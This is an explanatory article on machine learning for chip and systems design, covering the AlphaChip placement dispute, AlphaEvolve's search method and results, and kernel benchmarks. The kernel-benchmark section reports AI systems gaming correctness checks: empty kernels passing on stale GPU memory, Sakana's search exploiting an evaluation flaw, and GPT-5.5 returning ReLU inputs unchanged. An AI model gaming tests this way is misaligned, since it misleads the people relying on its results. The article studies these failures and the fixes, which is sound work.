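Cheng and colleagues tested three open-source processor designs, each in a 45 nm and a 12 nm version. These are names for generations of manufacturing technology, and 12 nm is the newer one. After each method had placed the macros, Cadence software completed the layout, so the researchers could compare final measurements as well as proxy costs. Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in four of the six cases and AlphaChip in the other two. On the two larger designs, human experts got better final results than AlphaChip.

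In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie and colleagues replied that this wasn't the method they had published. Their objections, and what the San Diego team later changed, were as follows:

| Objection | 2023 study | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned Google's pre-trained model, and also pre-trained its own |
| Too little computing | 8 GPUs and 26 collectors | 8 GPUs and 256 collectors |
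| Training stopped too early | 200 rounds in the standard recipe | 400 rounds where needed, with repeats for failed runs |
| Old manufacturing processes | 45 nm and 12 nm | Added 7 nm |
| No peer review | Invited conference paper | Peer-reviewed journal paper |

The *Nature* experiments used 16 GPUs and 512 collectors, which are programs that play placement games to gather experience for training. The objection about older processes has a physical basis. Below 10 nm, congestion becomes a problem at lower densities, and the best weights for the proxy cost may differ. Goldie and colleagues also pointed out that the training curves for four of the six cases either went wrong partway or had not levelled off.

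These objections were serious, because a method that learns from earlier chips should be tested after it has trained on some. They also weaken figures that other critics took from the 2023 runs. Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* quotes Patrick Madden, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, who found that Google's method used 35% more wire than RePlAce on average across 18 designs. Madden used San Diego's results for Google's method, so his average has the same limitations.

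#### Whether AlphaChip had a head start

In their 2023 study, Cheng and colleagues charged that the *Nature* paper had not mentioned that AlphaChip's clustering step used a rough layout made by commercial software. In their tests, designs that started from this layout used 7% to 10% less wire than designs that started from a useless one, in which every part sat at the same point.

Goldie and colleagues called this test contrived. They said that AlphaChip's policy is never given the rough layout, and that stacking every part on one spot had simply spoiled the clusters. In their own test, on one block of a sixth-generation TPU, they removed the rough layout and wirelength hardly changed, falling from 5,176 to 5,133. A reader of Communications of the ACM objected that the test used a single new block with plenty of empty space, where even a careless layout might do well.

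The San Diego team's later work mostly supports Google on this point. Using the newer code and 7 nm Ariane, Cheng and colleagues got proxy costs of 0.925 to 0.939 from three useless starting layouts, compared with 0.965 from the proper one. Leaving out the starting layout raised the proxy cost to 0.986, but the finished wires were slightly shorter than with it.

#### Markov's meta-analysis and the *Nature* addendum

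In *The False Dawn* (2023), Igor Markov, a specialist in chip layout, combined "Stronger Baselines" and the San Diego study in a wider attack on the *Nature* paper. Communications of the ACM published a later version in 2024 as *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. Markov argued that the six-hour figure left out pre-training and that five blocks were too few to support claims about noisy timing measurements. He also thought the method was limited because AlphaChip places each macro once and in order, whereas annealing can swap two macros at any time. AlphaChip's coarse grid, he added, pushes small macros apart. On one IBM circuit, "Stronger Baselines" had reported a wirelength of 44.1 for the RL layout and 27.5 for RePlAce's.

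Goldie and colleagues responded that Markov had no new data and had argued that because the method shouldn't work, any evidence that it did must be fraudulent. They also said he had failed to disclose that he had co-written "Stronger Baselines" and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. A reference list published by TILOS, the institute that hosts the San Diego team's code, does name him among the manuscript's six authors. His preprint had called the two evaluations "independent", and they were independent of each other, but he was an author of one.

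Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean developed AlphaChip and Kahng helped develop RePlAce. But readers can check some of Markov's points without trusting him. For example, the proxy cost has no term for timing, so any improvement in timing would have to be indirect.

*Nature* added a warning to the paper in September 2023 while it investigated. According to Goldie and colleagues, the journal finished its review in April 2024 and an editor told them that there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 it removed the warning and published an addendum in which the developers described the method in more detail and said Google had used it on blocks with more than 500 macros. Google also released a model pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks and gave the method its present name.

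In Markov's view, the addendum answered none of the major concerns. The review is evidence against his claim that the paper should be withdrawn, but it couldn't replace a public comparison. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told Communications of the ACM that nobody could say Google's claims were wrong, but that the company could have published results on public benchmarks. The released model allowed others to run that comparison.

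### The 2026 reassessment

Cheng and colleagues repeated and extended their study with Google's pre-trained model. They used the same three designs, now in three technologies, for nine test cases. Ariane has 133 macros and about 100,000 standard cells. BlackParrot, a four-core processor, has 220 macros and 700,000 to 800,000 cells. MemPoolGroup, the largest, has 324 macros and over 2.5 million cells.

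The researchers checked that they were running AlphaChip properly by training it on Google's own version of Ariane. They reached a proxy cost of 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with the pre-trained model, both better than Google's best posted result of 0.787, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the rest of their results.

They also improved the simulated annealing baseline. Their new program runs 80 copies of annealing at once and, after each tenth of the run, copies the eight best layouts over the others, much like the copying step in evolutionary search. It used a quarter as many processor threads as the 2023 version. On the 45 nm MemPoolGroup, it cut annealing's proxy cost from 1.489 to 1.175, while AlphaChip's fell from 1.253 to 1.108 with the newer code and pre-training.

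#### Proxy costs and final measurements

Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine cases. AlphaChip had the lowest in the other three, which were all versions of MemPoolGroup, the largest design. AlphaChip had a lower proxy cost than RePlAce in every case. Some margins were small, such as on the 12 nm Ariane, where annealing's cost was 0.692 and AlphaChip's was 0.695.

For a chip designer, the finished layout matters more. One important measurement is total negative slack. If the clock allows a signal 1.3 nanoseconds and the signal takes 1.4, its slack is −0.1 nanoseconds. Total negative slack adds up all such shortfalls, so a figure closer to zero is better. The results for the 45 nm BlackParrot show how far the final measurements can depart from the proxy:

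| Placer | Proxy cost | Finished wire | Total negative slack | Computing, in CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.970 | 33.2 m | −1,487 ns | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | −3,013 ns | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 m | −868 ns | 0.31 |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 m | −356 ns | 2.64 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 m | −322 ns | Not applicable |

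Annealing has the best proxy cost and the worst timing, and the human experts have the worst proxy cost and the best timing.

AlphaChip did best against annealing on timing. Cheng and colleagues say it had better total negative slack in six of the nine cases, although their results table appears to show five. Annealing had shorter finished wires in seven. The timing results are noisy, however. On the 7 nm Ariane, the main comparison gives −105 nanoseconds for AlphaChip and −141 for annealing. When the researchers ran annealing with ten different random seeds, its slack ranged from −37 to −141, with an average of −94. The main comparison therefore used the worst of the ten runs, and an average one would have beaten AlphaChip's single run. AlphaChip might also have done better with another seed, since nine runs trained from scratch ranged from −60 to −355.

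The comparison with human experts is clearer, and mostly favours the experts. They came from IBM Research, ETH Zurich and San Diego, and produced each layout in under 12 hours. BlackParrot and MemPoolGroup provide six of the nine cases. In five of those six, the experts' layouts were better than AlphaChip's on every final measurement. In the sixth, AlphaChip's layout was better only in standard-cell area, which was less than 0.1% smaller. On Ariane, AlphaChip's wires were shorter in two of the three versions, but the experts' layouts had less negative slack in all three.

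For these designs, there is therefore strong evidence against the 2021 claim that AlphaChip matches or beats people on all key metrics. This evidence doesn't show that AlphaChip would lose to Google's engineers on TPU blocks, where both the human designers and the circuits are different.

Goldie and colleagues had also objected to comparisons with commercial software, since a closed product released after their work might include ideas from it. To test this, Cheng and colleagues ran three versions of Cadence's placer on the 7 nm Ariane, the oldest from 2019, before the *Nature* paper appeared. The 2019 version used 13% less wire than AlphaChip, though its timing was somewhat worse.

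#### Computing

In the BlackParrot table's CPU-hours, each GPU counts as ten CPUs, a conversion taken from the *Nature* paper. AlphaChip ran for 64.01 hours with eight GPUs and 256 collectors, which gives (8 × 10 + 256) × 64.01 = 21,507 CPU-hours. Annealing used 80 processor threads for 11.2 hours, or 896 CPU-hours. AlphaChip needed 24 times as much computing, not counting Google's pre-training. At the cloud prices the researchers quote, its run would cost about $2,100 and the annealing run about $36.

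Some of the gap arises because the researchers allowed AlphaChip up to 400 rounds of training, twice the number Google suggests, so that nobody could say they had stopped too soon. With half the computing, AlphaChip would still use about 12 times as much as annealing. Even $2,100 is a small sum in the design of a commercial chip, and a company would gladly pay it for a better layout. The cost counts against AlphaChip mainly because annealing and Cadence's placer often gave better layouts for less money.

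#### How well the proxy predicts the result

To test the proxy directly, Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts of the 7 nm Ariane with proxy costs below 1.0 and completed each one. They used the Kendall correlation to compare the ranking by proxy cost with the ranking by each final measurement. If there are no ties, a correlation of τ means that a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs are in the same order in both rankings, compared with an average of half for random guessing.

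| Final measurement | Correlation with proxy cost | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Finished wirelength | 0.402 | 70% |
| Power | 0.320 | 66% |
| Total negative slack | 0.090 | 55% |
| Standard-cell area | 0.058 | 53% |
| Worst negative slack | 0.051 | 53% |

Among good layouts, then, a lower proxy cost is a moderate guide to shorter wires and lower power but says almost nothing about timing.

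The 2023 study had reached a similar conclusion from 15 layouts. Goldie and colleagues replied that a weak positive correlation is normal for a training target, and that next-word prediction, which language models train on, is also a noisy target. They also objected that the study used a single 45 nm design and excluded layouts that scored worse on the proxy. The objection about excluded layouts is sound, because correlations tend to be weaker over a narrow range. But a proxy might reliably reject terrible layouts and still fail to rank good ones. A search spends its later stages choosing among good layouts, which is where extra computing is supposed to help. The newer test moved to 7 nm but still used a single design.

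MMap-MuZero had the same problem with its reward. More search can't fix it, since a better optimiser will only find layouts that score better on the proxy. Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise Can Be Helpful for Reinforcement Learning-Based Macro Placement*, instead adjust layouts repeatedly using feedback from the finished design, as human experts do. They report total negative slack 32.5% better on average than the next-best method. The developers ran these tests themselves, and the field's history is a reason to wait for others to repeat them. Rana, Bacchav and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarker*, found two conference papers that gave the same learned placer, ChiPFormer, wirelength scores of 1.67 and 3.35. RePlAce's confirmed score is about 2.15, so ChiPFormer is either clearly better than RePlAce or much worse, depending on which paper is right.

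#### What pre-training adds

Google was right that leaving out pre-training had put AlphaChip at a disadvantage. Google's pre-trained model gave proxy costs 8% to 15% lower than training from scratch on BlackParrot and on the two versions of MemPoolGroup where a direct comparison is possible. On the 7 nm and 12 nm versions of Ariane, the gain was under 2%. Cheng and colleagues also found that training on Ariane took about as long to reach a good layout with or without pre-training, whereas Google's researchers had reported that it took five times longer from scratch. But in January 2022, Google wrote in the notes to its public code that its results from scratch on Ariane were as good as the pre-trained ones in the *Nature* paper, or better.

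Pre-training made the greatest difference on a 532-macro block that the researchers built by joining four copies of Google's Ariane. Three attempts to train from scratch failed, but with Google's pre-trained model, AlphaChip produced a layout with a proxy cost of 0.707. This supports the developers' claim that experience on other chips transfers, and makes it more plausible that they have used the method on blocks of more than 500 macros, as they say. Annealing still did slightly better, at 0.693, and took 10 hours to AlphaChip's 189.

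The researchers had less success when they did the pre-training themselves. Following Google's instructions, they made variants of a design by flipping it or shifting its external connections, then trained on those. On Ariane, these models did worse than Google's in all three technologies. On the 45 nm MemPoolGroup, pre-training worked with three or four variants but failed with seven and with both sets of five. Google may well have solved such problems internally, but an outside team that wants to pre-train on its own chips would have to solve them again. Having the full pre-training procedure matters because learning from earlier designs is AlphaChip's main advantage over annealing.

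Training was also unpredictable. Two AlphaChip runs on the 12 nm Ariane used the same machine, netlist and random seed, but one learned to place the macros and the other never improved. The annealing program gives the same layout each time it runs with a given seed.

### Remaining differences from Google's set-up

The San Diego team still used half as many GPUs and collectors as the *Nature* experiments, although they list no remaining gaps against any of Google's objections. This gap is probably the least important, since a 2022 paper by Google researchers recommends the eight-GPU arrangement, and more collectors mainly make training faster.

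The way AlphaChip positions the standard-cell clusters may matter more. Cheng and colleagues kept the force-directed method from 2021 because they wanted to test the original claims. Goldie and colleagues now recommend DREAMPlace, a newer placer that runs on GPUs, and say it gives better results. Cheng and colleagues tried AlphaChip with DREAMPlace on three designs, but left the results out of the journal paper on the reviewers' advice and posted them with their code. The main comparison therefore tests the published method with Google's released training, and Google's engineers may use something better.

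The 7 nm evidence is also incomplete. The researchers finished their layouts in an academic model of a 7 nm process, which no factory uses. The public files for Google's real 7 nm Ariane lack the information needed to route the wires and measure timing. As a result, no public test compares AlphaChip's final measurements with those of other placers in a commercial process below 10 nm.

Another difference is how closely the pre-training blocks resemble the target. Google pre-trains on blocks from earlier TPUs, such as memory controllers and on-chip networks, then lays out their successors. The San Diego team applied a model trained on TPU blocks to general-purpose processors, which is a harder test of transfer. AlphaChip could be more useful to a company that designs similar chips every year than these results suggest. Google could settle this by releasing a few older TPU blocks with the layouts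 that its engineers and AlphaChip each made for them.

Google does not appear to have published a detailed reply to the 2026 revision. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no journal or conference paper in which anyone else had reproduced the *Nature* results. Google says that a second team at the company reproduced them before the code became public, but this team also had access to the private blocks.

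### What use in TPUs can and can't show

The developers' other answer to the critics is that Google builds chips with AlphaChip's layouts. Markov suggested that the company might be using inferior layouts to support its own research. Goldie and colleagues call that absurd, because TPUs are a multi-billion-dollar project and far more important to Google than a paper. They add that it took them a long time to win the TPU team's trust, even after their layouts measured better. The argument is reasonable, because a design team that answers for a chip's speed and reliability has little reason to accept bad layouts, and the number of AlphaChip layouts it accepted rose from 10 to 25 over three generations. At a minimum, AlphaChip can produce layouts good enough to manufacture, and Google's engineers preferred them to the alternatives they had for those blocks.

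The count is much weaker evidence that AlphaChip is the best available method. It includes only the layouts that engineers chose. If a team tries several placers on every block and keeps the best result, a placer that wins on a quarter of the blocks will appear in every chip, even if another wins on half. The count also doesn't show how much computing each method had, how much people edited the layouts afterwards, or which later additions to the software were responsible for the results. The *Nature* paper mentioned a final clean-up by simulated annealing, and Markov noted that the paper never measured this step's contribution.

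Deployment also can't show how much faster AlphaChip makes a TPU. Shorter wires in 25 blocks may save some power or make it easier to meet the clock speed, but a new generation also has a new architecture and often a new manufacturing process. Google has published wirelength comparisons for these layouts, but no measurement of a whole TPU with and without them.

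## Language models that rewrite kernels, schedulers and circuits

The learned tools described so far each solve one kind of problem. To use RL on a new problem, a team must decide what information the policy receives, which actions it can take and how to reward it, and then train it. AlphaEvolve skips most of that work by searching over program text. Many engineering decisions are already written as short pieces of code, such as a formula that ranks machines or a rule that divides up a matrix, and a language model can edit any of them.

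### One round of the search

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, set out what the user has to provide. The first item is an evaluator, which can return several scores at once, with higher scores being better. The second is a complete starting program, with comments that mark the parts AlphaEvolve may change. Those parts can be crude, such as a function that always returns the same number. One round then goes as follows:

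1. The system draws a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others for inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and some instructions. The user can add background material, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model suggests edits. Each one quotes a passage of the existing code and gives a replacement.
4. The system applies the edits and runs the evaluator on the new program.
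5. It stores promising programs in the database with their scores, so they can appear in later prompts.

The 2025 version used two of Google's Gemini models. Flash, which is faster, produced most of the suggestions, while Pro, which is more capable, produced better ones.

If every prompt contained only the best program so far, the search could get stuck on variants of one idea. The database therefore combines two older techniques from evolutionary search. One keeps several populations that evolve largely apart. The other, MAP-Elites, sorts programs by some trait and keeps the best of each kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to encryption software, mentions program length and code complexity as possible traits.

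AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions from small language models. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of suggestions. With fewer candidates, it can use far more computing time on each one, up to about 100 hours.

Novikov and colleagues tested the design by removing one part at a time. On two mathematical problems, the search did worse when the models received the same starting program every time, and also when the prompts left out the added context. On one of the problems, they also tried using only a small model, which gave worse results too. These tests support the basic design, but they don't show how much the evolutionary part contributes on Google's own infrastructure, where a good model might find a small improvement in a few tries.

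The mathematical results show how widely the method applies. One program that AlphaEvolve wrote found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. On a set of more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

### A formula instead of a policy

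Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns jobs to machines in the company's data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processor cores are free, those cores are stranded, because no new job can use them. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule that ranks the machines able to take a job. Let c be the job's processor requirement divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and m the same ratio for memory. The new rule is

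score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score, subject to its other objectives. Suppose a job needs 2 cores and 8 GB of memory:

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.00 |
| B | 4 | 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.88 |
| C | 8 | 16 GB | 0.25 | 0.5 | −3.25 |

The rule selects machine A, although it has the least free capacity. The sum m/c + c/m is smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule favours machines on which the job would use up cores and memory in the same proportion. On machine B, the job would leave 2 cores and 56 GB of memory free, and much of that memory could end up stranded.

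An engineer can check this rule by hand, which nobody can do with the weights of an RL policy. Novikov and colleagues say they chose AlphaEvolve over deep RL for this reason and because the code performed better, although they give no figures for the RL version. The language model runs only during the search. The finished rule needs a few arithmetic operations, whereas the memory allocator Llama runs a neural network for each new prediction.

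An advantage of RL is that device-placement and chip-placement policies can carry experience from one problem to the next in their weights. In the 2025 version of AlphaEvolve, the Gemini models' weights stayed fixed, so anything learned about one kernel stayed in that search's database. Novikov and colleagues suggest training later models on AlphaEvolve's results, which would remove this limitation.

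### Google's 2025 results

Google measured all of the following results itself. The figures come from the white paper by Novikov and colleagues and the accompanying announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

| Target | Result | Baseline | How Google checked it | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borg's ranking rule | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average | The rule then in production | Simulation on unseen workloads, then measurements after release | All of Google's data centres |
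| Matrix multiplication kernel | 23% faster on average, and 1% less training time for Gemini | A rule written by experts | Timing on real TPUs | Gemini training |
| FlashAttention kernel | Up to 32.5% faster | Code produced by the XLA compiler | Random inputs, then review by experts | None stated |
| TPU arithmetic circuit | Unnecessary bits removed | A highly optimised existing circuit | Verification and review by TPU designers | An upcoming TPU |

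The scheduling result has the best support because Google tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, then measured the gain again after introducing it everywhere. A bad rule could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine unable to run it, because Borg removes such machines before the ranking starts.

AlphaEvolve searched for a better way to choose tile sizes for the matrix kernel. A chip multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles. Tiles that are too small cause extra data movement, and tiles that are too large don't fit in fast memory. The best size depends on the matrices' shapes. Google collected shapes from the kernel's users, gave half of them to the search and kept the other half for testing. Since AlphaEvolve could change only the tile sizes, the underlying calculation stayed the same.

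The kernel result also shows how a large gain in one component can have a small effect on the whole system. If a 23% speed-up cut training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 4% to 5% of that time. Even 1% saves a lot of money on a model of Gemini's size, but that doesn't show whether such savings speed up the next round of AI development. Google also says the search took days, compared with the months engineers would have needed, though its announcement says weeks.

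The 23% was measured against the experts' rule. The usual automatic alternative, autotuning, tries many tile sizes for each shape and keeps the fastest. Novikov and colleagues note that users have to repeat this for every new shape, which interrupts their work. They don't report how fast the kernel runs with autotuned sizes, so it isn't clear how close AlphaEvolve's rule comes to the best available speed.

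FlashAttention is a widely used method for computing attention, the operation by which a language model relates each part of a text to the others. AlphaEvolve made a FlashAttention kernel about a third faster on a GPU by editing the intermediate code that XLA generates for it, which engineers rarely touch. It also made the steps that prepare the kernel's inputs and process its outputs 15% faster. Both gains are for one configuration of one model, so they may not apply to attention in general.

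The circuit is the weakest of the four results. AlphaEvolve removed unneeded bits from a circuit description written in Verilog, a hardware design language. Novikov and colleagues disclose that synthesis tools, which later turn such descriptions into logic gates, independently found the same improvement. The finished chip might therefore have been the same without AlphaEvolve. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) were less careful in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, Google's marketing announcement of a private preview for customers. They wrote that the system had accelerated the design of the next TPUs by finding more efficient arithmetic circuits.

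### The May 2026 update

A year later, Google DeepMind reported (*AlphaEvolve*, 2026) that the system had become a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool in designing the next generation of TPUs. It had also found better cache replacement policies in two days, a task that had taken people months.

Spanner, Google's distributed database, writes new data to sorted files and later merges them, so it writes the same data to storage more than once. AlphaEvolve also improved the rules for merging, which cut write amplification (the amount written to storage divided by the amount users asked to write) by 20%. Google also credits it with ideas for compiler strategies that reduced the storage software takes up by nearly 9%.

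These figures are harder to assess than those from 2025 because Google published them without describing the tests. The update also quotes Jeff Dean, who said AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next TPUs. The update doesn't identify the circuit. If it is the one from 2025, "counterintuitive" is an odd description, because ordinary synthesis tools also found that change.

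Some of the reported gains come from Google's customers. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models, and the chemistry software company Schrödinger trained and ran models of the forces between atoms about four times faster. The announcement doesn't say how well engineers had tuned either system beforehand.

### Versions outside Google

Other developers soon built their own versions of AlphaEvolve's method. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve among the open-source ones. A later system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. It also did better than OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine when run with matching budgets. The second comparison is fairer, since the first sets new runs against published scores.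 Together, they suggest that Google's results don't depend on anything it has kept secret, at least on problems where solutions can be scored quickly and exactly.

For computer systems, the main outside evidence comes from Berkeley. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) used OpenEvolve on four kinds of problem:

- scheduling jobs across several cloud regions
- balancing the load among the experts of a mixture-of-experts model
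- arranging database queries that call a language model
- ordering database transactions

The Berkeley researchers argue that systems research suits this kind of search especially well. A researcher can check a new scheduling rule by running it on a fixed set of workloads, in a real system or a simulator, and measuring the result. Google could do this for Borg because it had years of records and a simulator. But a fixed set of workloads covers only recorded conditions, so a rule can fit them closely and then do badly when demand changes. This is why Google's test on unseen workloads is important.

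### Kernel benchmarks and how models cheated on them

Kernels are the most studied use of language models in this field, because a program can compile, check and time one within seconds or minutes. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, collected 250 tasks written in PyTorch. For each one, a language model has to write a GPU kernel that gives the same output in less time. The main measure is

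fast_p = (number of tasks with a correct kernel more than p times as fast as the baseline) / (number of tasks).

If a model writes correct kernels for 200 of the 250 tasks and 100 of those run faster than PyTorch, fast₁ is 40%. If 25 of them are more than twice as fast as PyTorch, fast₂ is 10%. An incorrect kernel counts as a failure however fast it runs, so the measure is only as reliable as the correctness test.

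#### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented a system that combines language models with evolutionary search to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPU programs. The company's headline claim was a speed-up of 10 to 100 times, but the median it reported over PyTorch was 1.34 times across 250 tasks. Some speed-ups were much larger, up to 381 times for one normalisation step and 147 times for one kind of matrix multiplication.

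Outsiders who tested the kernels could not confirm the speed-ups, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Within days, Sakana admitted that its system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. In a statement copied in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, the company credited readers with finding the problem. Sakana said it had since strengthened the evaluation code and was revising its paper and results.

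Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports more cases of the same kind of fault, including kernels that do nothing and still pass. This can happen when the test runs the PyTorch version first, leaving the right answer in a region of GPU memory that is then freed and reused for the new kernel's output. If the kernel writes nothing, the old answer is still there, so the test records a correct result and an extremely short running time. Other submissions called PyTorch's own functions in place of a new kernel, or included a real kernel that the program never used.

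All of this can happen without any intention to deceive, because the search keeps whatever scores well, and an empty kernel scores very well when the test is faulty. A larger search is more likely to find a kernel that exploits the fault.

The lab tightened the tests in response, and other researchers have added stricter conditions. According to *AscendCraft* (2026), the updated KernelBench uses larger arrays, so each kernel runs for more than 15 milliseconds. In the earlier tests, the fixed delay in starting a kernel could take up most of the measured time. *The FM Agent* (2025) reduced the permitted numerical error from 0.01 to 0.0001 and raised the number of timed runs from 10 to 128.

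#### A fairer baseline

In July 2026, Zhang, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Stanford found that two problems remained (*KernelBench-Verified*, 2026). They tested seven language models on Nvidia H200 GPUs, giving each model five independent attempts at each task and counting its fastest correct kernel. One of the researchers, Azalia Mirhoseini, had also worked on AlphaChip and the original KernelBench.

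The first problem was the baseline. Modern Nvidia GPUs have special units for matrix multiplication, and PyTorch can use them for ordinary 32-bit numbers, at slightly lower precision, if the user changes one setting. KernelBench had left that setting off, so a generated kernel could appear much faster just by using units that most users would already have turned on. With the setting on, PyTorch itself ran more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of the tasks.

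The second was the choice of test inputs, which were all random numbers between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 exploited this on ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. If the array was the size used in the test, its kernel simply returned the input. That output is correct when no number is negative, and the shortcut produced an apparent speed-up of 374 times. Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests with the inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 or −1.

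With both corrections, GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its correct kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. It was still the best of the seven models, none of which beat PyTorch on average at any level of difficulty. The baseline correction mattered most for tasks that chain several operations, where it alone reduced GPT-5.5's average speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88. On single operations, the hidden tests alone reduced it from 1.37 to 1.17.

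These averages understate how useful the models could be. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on about half the tasks, and an engineer would keep those kernels and use PyTorch for the rest. Google DeepMind's researchers proposed the same arrangement for memory mapping. Zhang and colleagues also didn't let the models time a kernel and then improve it, a step that AlphaEvolve repeats thousands of times. Their study is good evidence that earlier scores were inflated, but it doesn't measure what a long search can do.

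### Improving kernels that experts wrote

*AscendGYM* (Bingwei Zhang, Jing Li and colleagues, 2026) tested longer searches on Huawei's Ascend chips. The benchmark has 48 tasks, and the researchers have reported results for the 17 easiest. In each task, the model has to speed up a working kernel from Huawei's software libraries or another production project, for input sizes taken from real workloads. This is closer to AlphaEvolve's work at Google than KernelBench is, because the baseline is code that engineers have already written for the chip.

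The models worked through a harness, software that lets a language model read files, run programs and see the results. Each search could test up to 80 versions of a kernel. About 70% of the combinations of model and harness averaged a speed-up of less than 1.2 times. Two combinations sped up all 17 kernels. Claude Opus 5 with Anthropic's Claude Code more than doubled the speed of seven, and GPT-5.6 with OpenAI's Codex did so for three.

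GPT-5.6's results depended heavily on the harness. It wrote correct kernels for every task with both Codex and Claude Code, but its average speed-up was about 1.69 times with Codex and only 1.05 times with Claude Code. The researchers timed each final kernel five more times, but those timings don't show how much a second search would have differed, so luck may explain some of the gap.

*AscendGYM* also takes the cost of the search into account. Its score is

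100 log₂ S − 50 Σ (Bₖ/B) Δgₖ,

where S is the final speed-up, B is the budget in tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), Bₖ is the number used by the end of attempt k, and Δgₖ is the improvement that attempt k made in log₂ of the speed-up. A model that doubles a kernel's speed in a single step scores 95 if it does so after 10% of the budget, and 55 if it takes 90%. Failed attempts use up tokens too. With Claude Code, Opus 5 typically needed 6.6 million tokens to make a kernel 10% faster.

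Whether the search is worth its cost depends on how often the kernel runs. In one task, the kernel runs 56 times whenever a small language model processes its input, and takes up 8.77% of the computing time. Doubling its speed would save about 4.4% of the total. A company that serves the model millions of times a day would recover the cost of the search quickly, but a researcher running one experiment might never recover it.

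Huawei's *CANN Bench* (2026) compares kernels with the limits of the hardware, which shows how much they could still improve. A kernel that is twice as fast as a poor baseline may still use only a small part of the chip's capacity. *D2K-Bench* (2026) tests a narrower skill, turning an expert's design into an efficient GPU kernel.

### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic compares its own models on a related task. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks, according to Audience Intelligence's *The Research Loop*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

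The rise between the two models is more informative than the 52-fold figure itself, because both worked on the same task and the later one was clearly much better at it. The size of a speed-up depends on how slow the starting code is. Code that nobody has tuned may have many easy improvements left, whereas Google's engineers had already worked on the kernel that AlphaEvolve made 23% faster. The result does not imply that Anthropic's models will train 52 times faster. Anthropic also reported the figure for its own models, and the KernelBench results are a reason for outsiders to examine its correctness checks.

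### Where the method breaks down

Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic score. It can't help with problems whose solutions people have to test by hand, as in many laboratory experiments. A language model can grade qualities that are hard to measure, like the simplicity of a program, but the developers did not optimise AlphaEvolve for this kind of grading.

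Even when a score is possible, writing a good one can take a long time. Google DeepMind said that its researchers set up most of the mathematical experiments in hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes them spending many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. These accounts can both be true because problems differ. The score for a problem like packing spheres fits in a few lines, but in other problems people discover what they forgot to specify only when the search exploits the omission.

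Slow evaluation is another obstacle, and adding machines only partly removes it. AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication program came from 15 successive edits, each building on earlier ones. If each edit needed a 100-hour test on one machine, the 15 edits would take 1,500 hours, or about two months, however many other candidates the system tested in parallel. To shorten this time, developers have to split each test among many machines or reject weak candidates early. AlphaEvolve can do both. It rejects weak candidates by starting with small, easy tests and running harder ones only on programs that pass, but the early tests may reject a program that would have done well on the full problem.

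Weak tests are the most dangerous problem because they make bad results look like successes. Google limited this risk in each of its four 2025 examples. The scheduling rule could only rank machines that Borg had already approved, and the matrix rule could only change tile sizes. AlphaEvolve had more freedom with the attention kernel and the TPU circuit, so Google had experts confirm that the kernel was correct for all possible inputs, and it put the circuit through hardware verification. Sakana's system could write whole kernels, and the failure was in its correctness check.

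Tschand and colleagues found the same pattern across more than 275 papers, and concluded that adoption depends more on having a way to verify results than on the model's ability. Verification becomes more pressing as language models improve. GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models on KernelBench-Verified, also wrote the kernel that skipped the ReLU calculation.

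## Do the gains compound?

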